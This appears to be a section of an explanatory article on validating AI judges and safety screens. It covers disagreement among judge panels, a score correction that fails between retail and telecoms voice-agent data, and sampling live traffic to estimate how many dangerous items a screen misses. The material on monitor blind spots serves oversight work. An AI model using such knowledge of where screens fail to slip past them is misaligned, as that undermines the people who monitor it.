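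Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, as judges to test a patch that makes modified chatbots safer. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of 275,966 responses, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels at random. They may have interpreted the instructions differently. The published agreement rates also imply that all three judges gave different answers on about 6% of responses, so some answers must have fallen outside a two-label scheme.

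The measured effect depended on the choice of judge. On one group of small Llama models, the majority vote put the patch's effect on safety at +8.5 points. Qwen alone put it at +12.1, while each of the other two judges put it at −0.1. The single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. Han and Takahashi conclude that the majority is the better measure, but the study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the majority was right or Qwen's votes skewed it.

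Panels help in some cases. The best panel in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study combined judges with opposite biases and was much less sensitive to wording than most single judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it. The researchers chose its members using results from the same tests, so the improvement may be smaller on new text. The panel's agreement with people was 70%, against 71% for the best single judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of chatbots' responses to people with psychosis, where the best single judge had a kappa of 0.75 and the panel 0.74.

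A security team can still choose items for human review by looking for those on which the judges on a panel disagree, but it shouldn't use a unanimous verdict as a substitute for a label.

### A correction that fits retail but not telecoms

If a judge's scores are always too low by the same proportion, a team can multiply them by a constant. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports data showing how badly such a correction can work on a different kind of text from the one it was set on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 graded 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents, about half from retail and half from telecoms. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent carried out only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them.

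| Average score | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Telecoms | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In retail, multiplying GPT-4.1's score by 1.36 makes it match the human score. The same correction raises its telecoms score only to 0.27, far below the human score of 0.99. A correction fitted on telecoms would multiply scores by about 5, giving retail a score of 2.55, although a share cannot exceed 1.

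Singh and colleagues define a high safety score as meaning that the agent behaved safely, so the judges were stricter than people about safety, although the paper says the opposite. They suspect that the trouble in telecoms came from cases where the agent handed a risky request to a human colleague. That was the safe choice, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the job. Multiplying the scores can't correct that misreading, but a clearer rubric might.

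They suggest fitting a straight-line correction for each measure, but haven't fitted or tested one. They think it would suit retail better because the judges' scores there correlated strongly with people's (0.91 and 0.94, against 0.30 and 0.59 in telecoms). However, these correlations compare averages on ten measures rather than scores for individual conversations. One measure, the number of conversation turns, has much larger values than most of the others, and without it the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

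### Labelling live traffic

A team can find these problems only by labelling items from its own traffic, including items the screen allowed. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, shows one way to do this. Its developers first ran their judge on 218 hand-made examples, each of which clearly met or broke one rule. The judge was right on 98.2% of them. They then checked it separately on real attempts by agents, because those are what it grades in use. Hand-made examples show which rules a judge can apply, but not how often it goes wrong on ordinary work.

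Blocked items are easy to check. In the earlier example of 100,000 items, the screen blocks 1,089, of which 90 are dangerous. A random sample of 200 blocked items would contain about 17 dangerous ones, enough for a rough estimate of precision.

The 98,911 allowed items include only ten dangerous ones, so a random sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none. By the 3/n rule, finding none would put the dangerous share of allowed items below 1.5%, so there could still be nearly 1,500 misses. The team couldn't tell a recall of 90% from one of 6%. They would need about 30,000 labels to lower the bound to ten misses.

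It helps to label a larger share of items where misses are likely. Suppose 2,000 allowed items scored just below the threshold and the team labels a random 200 of them. Each dangerous item it finds represents ten of the 2,000. The team still needs a random sample of the other allowed items, because a new kind of attack may get a very low score. That sample can reveal a large failure nobody thought to look for, though it won't measure a tiny miss rate. For rare attacks, the team can also send known dangerous examples through the live screen and count how many get past.

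A judge needs to be checked again whenever the model, prompt or traffic changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which is unrelated to the March audit, made over 10,000 judgments and found that rewording the prompt changed 25% of outcomes. To compare an old and a new version, a team can run both on the same live items and label only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 120 of 10,000 messages and the new version is right on 75 of them, it makes 30 fewer errors than the old one, regardless of the correct labels for the other 9,880. The team should count misses and false alarms separately, because a drop in total errors could hide several extra misses. It still needs the random samples, since this comparison can't find errors that both versions make.

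Traffic can change even if nobody changes the screen, so the team should also track the share of items the screen blocks. A sudden rise or fall is a reason to label a new sample and find the cause. When the agents in *Remembering More, Risking More* were given a memory, the share of responses that the judge flagged rose from 13% to 34%. Unsafe responses and false alarms had both become more common, and only the human labels made it possible to tell them apart.
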